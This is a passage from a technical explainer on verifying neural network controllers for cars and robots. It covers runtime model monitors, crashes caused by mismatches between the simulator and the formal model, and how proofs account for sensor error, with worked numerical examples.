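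No real measurement satisfies the equation exactly, so the engineer has to allow a tolerance. The safety proof needs the same tolerance, or the monitor would accept motion that the proof does not cover.

An alarm can also come too late. Suppose the gap in the cruise control example is 3.2 and closing at 25. The braking distance is 3.125, so the state is inside the invariant region. But the brakes are worn and slow the car at 80 instead of 100. The monitor cannot detect this until the car brakes hard. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the closing speed is 17 instead of the predicted 15, and the alarm goes off. By then the gap is 1.1 and the car needs 1.8 to stop. The engineer can prevent this crash only by assuming weaker brakes in the model from the start, as the highway model does with its guaranteed deceleration b.

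### When the simulator disagrees with the model

Engineers usually train and test a controller in a simulator, which may contradict the formal model. Prebet and colleagues add this gap to the often-discussed one between simulation and reality. In the highway study, the simulator differed from the written specification in its brake action, its braking strength, the behaviour of the car in front and, occasionally, its range of speeds. Because of these differences, the guarded test runs used a check of the invariant region instead of a full model monitor.

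Such differences are easy to introduce by accident. The simulator takes the range of accelerations as a minimum and a maximum. If a user supplies a list of the three intended values instead, it uses only the first two, without warning, and spaces the three actions evenly between them. With the list −5, 0 and 5, the actions become −5, −2.5 and 0, so "idle" brakes gently and "accelerate" holds the speed.

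The strangest disagreement was that some simulations ended in crashes that the dL proof rules out. With the network trained on sudden braking, the car made an emergency stop instead of following the network but still crashed in 181 simulations in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car. All of these runs began in a state where braking should have been enough to prevent a crash.

Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the way the simulator calculates motion. It uses Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats the speed as constant during each one. The usual version uses the speed at the start of the step, so a braking car travels slightly too far in every step. For a car braking from speed v with steps of length h, the error adds up to vh/2 by the time it stops. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop.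 With ten steps per second the calculated distance is 91.5 metres, and with a hundred it is 90.15 metres.

If a stationary car is 91 metres away, ignoring the cars' length, the coarse simulation produces a crash that the equations rule out. These false crashes disappeared with finer steps. Almost all the crashes caused by the network remained, so numerical error does not explain the network's failures. Without the proof, there would have been no reason to question the 221 other crashes.

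In this case the model was right and the simulator wrong, but the reverse could have been true. Prebet and colleagues had to decide whether to change the network's actions to fit the model or build a different model to fit the simulator. They followed the written specification, but note that one may not always be available. Even when the model and the simulator agree, both may differ from the real road.

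### When the sensors are wrong

A sensor error changes what the network sees, but the car is still in its true state. The monitor condition therefore has to hold between the true state and the action that the network chooses for the measured one. For the toy car with T = 1 and a reading that is off by e, the condition is

p + v(p + e) > 0

where v(p + e) is the network's output for the measured position. The second toy network tolerates any sensor error below 1, although it could not tolerate even a small error in its velocity. At p = 0.1 and with an error of 0.25, it reads 0.35 and the car still stands still. With an error of 1.5, it reads 1.6, drives backwards at 0.48 and hits the wall.

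In cruise control, sensor errors force the network to brake harder. Suppose the sensors report a gap of 5 that is closing at 25:

| Possible sensor error | Braking must exceed |
|---|---|
| none | 21.6 |
| true closing speed up to 1 higher | 33.4 |
| true gap up to 0.5 smaller | 40.2 |
| both | 52.1 |

Each uncertain measurement also adds a variable to the query. The cruise control query then has four unknowns instead of two, so the polynomial part of the search takes more computation.

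An example that Daggitt and colleagues proved safe in all four proof assistants shows exactly how much of a safety margin the sensors use up. A car drives along a road in a crosswind, and at each step the network changes its sideways velocity by some amount u. If x is the present sideways position and x₀ the previous one, the next position is

2x − x₀ + u + w

where w is the change in the wind, at most 1 in either direction. The network only has readings s and s₀, each off by up to 0.25, so 2s − s₀ can differ from 2x − x₀ by 0.75. The verifier proves that 2s − s₀ + u always lies between −1.25 and 1.25. Adding the three limits, 1.25 + 0.75 + 1, shows that the car stays within 3 of the centre line. With perfect sensors, the network could use a limit of 2 instead of 1.25.

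In the game of Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, the disturber's first move models sensor errors. They proved their small robot controller safe with errors of up to 0.25 in both the position reading and the velocity. When the robot touches a wall, it backs away at a speed of 0.5. If the position reading is 0.25 too large, it backs away at only 0.256, and if the motor is also off by 0.25, it still backs away at 0.006. Their larger studies, on cruise control and aircraft, cover errors in the network's output but not in the sensor readings.

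An engineer without a proved envelope can use the method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025). For each state, the method computes the closest the system can come to failure within a fixed time if the errors are as harmful as possible. If this value is positive, the state is safe for that time.

Such calculations normally assume that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing the controller first. They combine the sensor, the software that estimates the state, the controller and the plant into one system, whose only inputs are the estimation error and outside disturbances. For a simple controller, they can find the worst error in each state exactly. For a neural network, a verifier bounds all the actions the network could choose within the error range,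 and the calculation uses the worst action within those bounds. The result is sound but may reject some safe states.

The method has been applied to a rover with a neural network controller and to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. It can also compare several settings of a controller and select the one with the largest safety margin. Its guarantee covers only the chosen time span, and the calculation usually runs on a grid over all states, which limits it to systems with few state variables.

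Both methods need a limit on the sensor error, and nobody can prove one for a camera. Engineers can measure the largest error in tests, but a GPS receiver that was accurate to a metre in every test may be far off in a tunnel. The model monitor can detect a sudden jump in the readings, because the plant's equations don't allow it, but it cannot detect a constant offset. If the sensor always reports the gap as half a metre too large, the difference between two readings is still correct, so every reading fits the equations.
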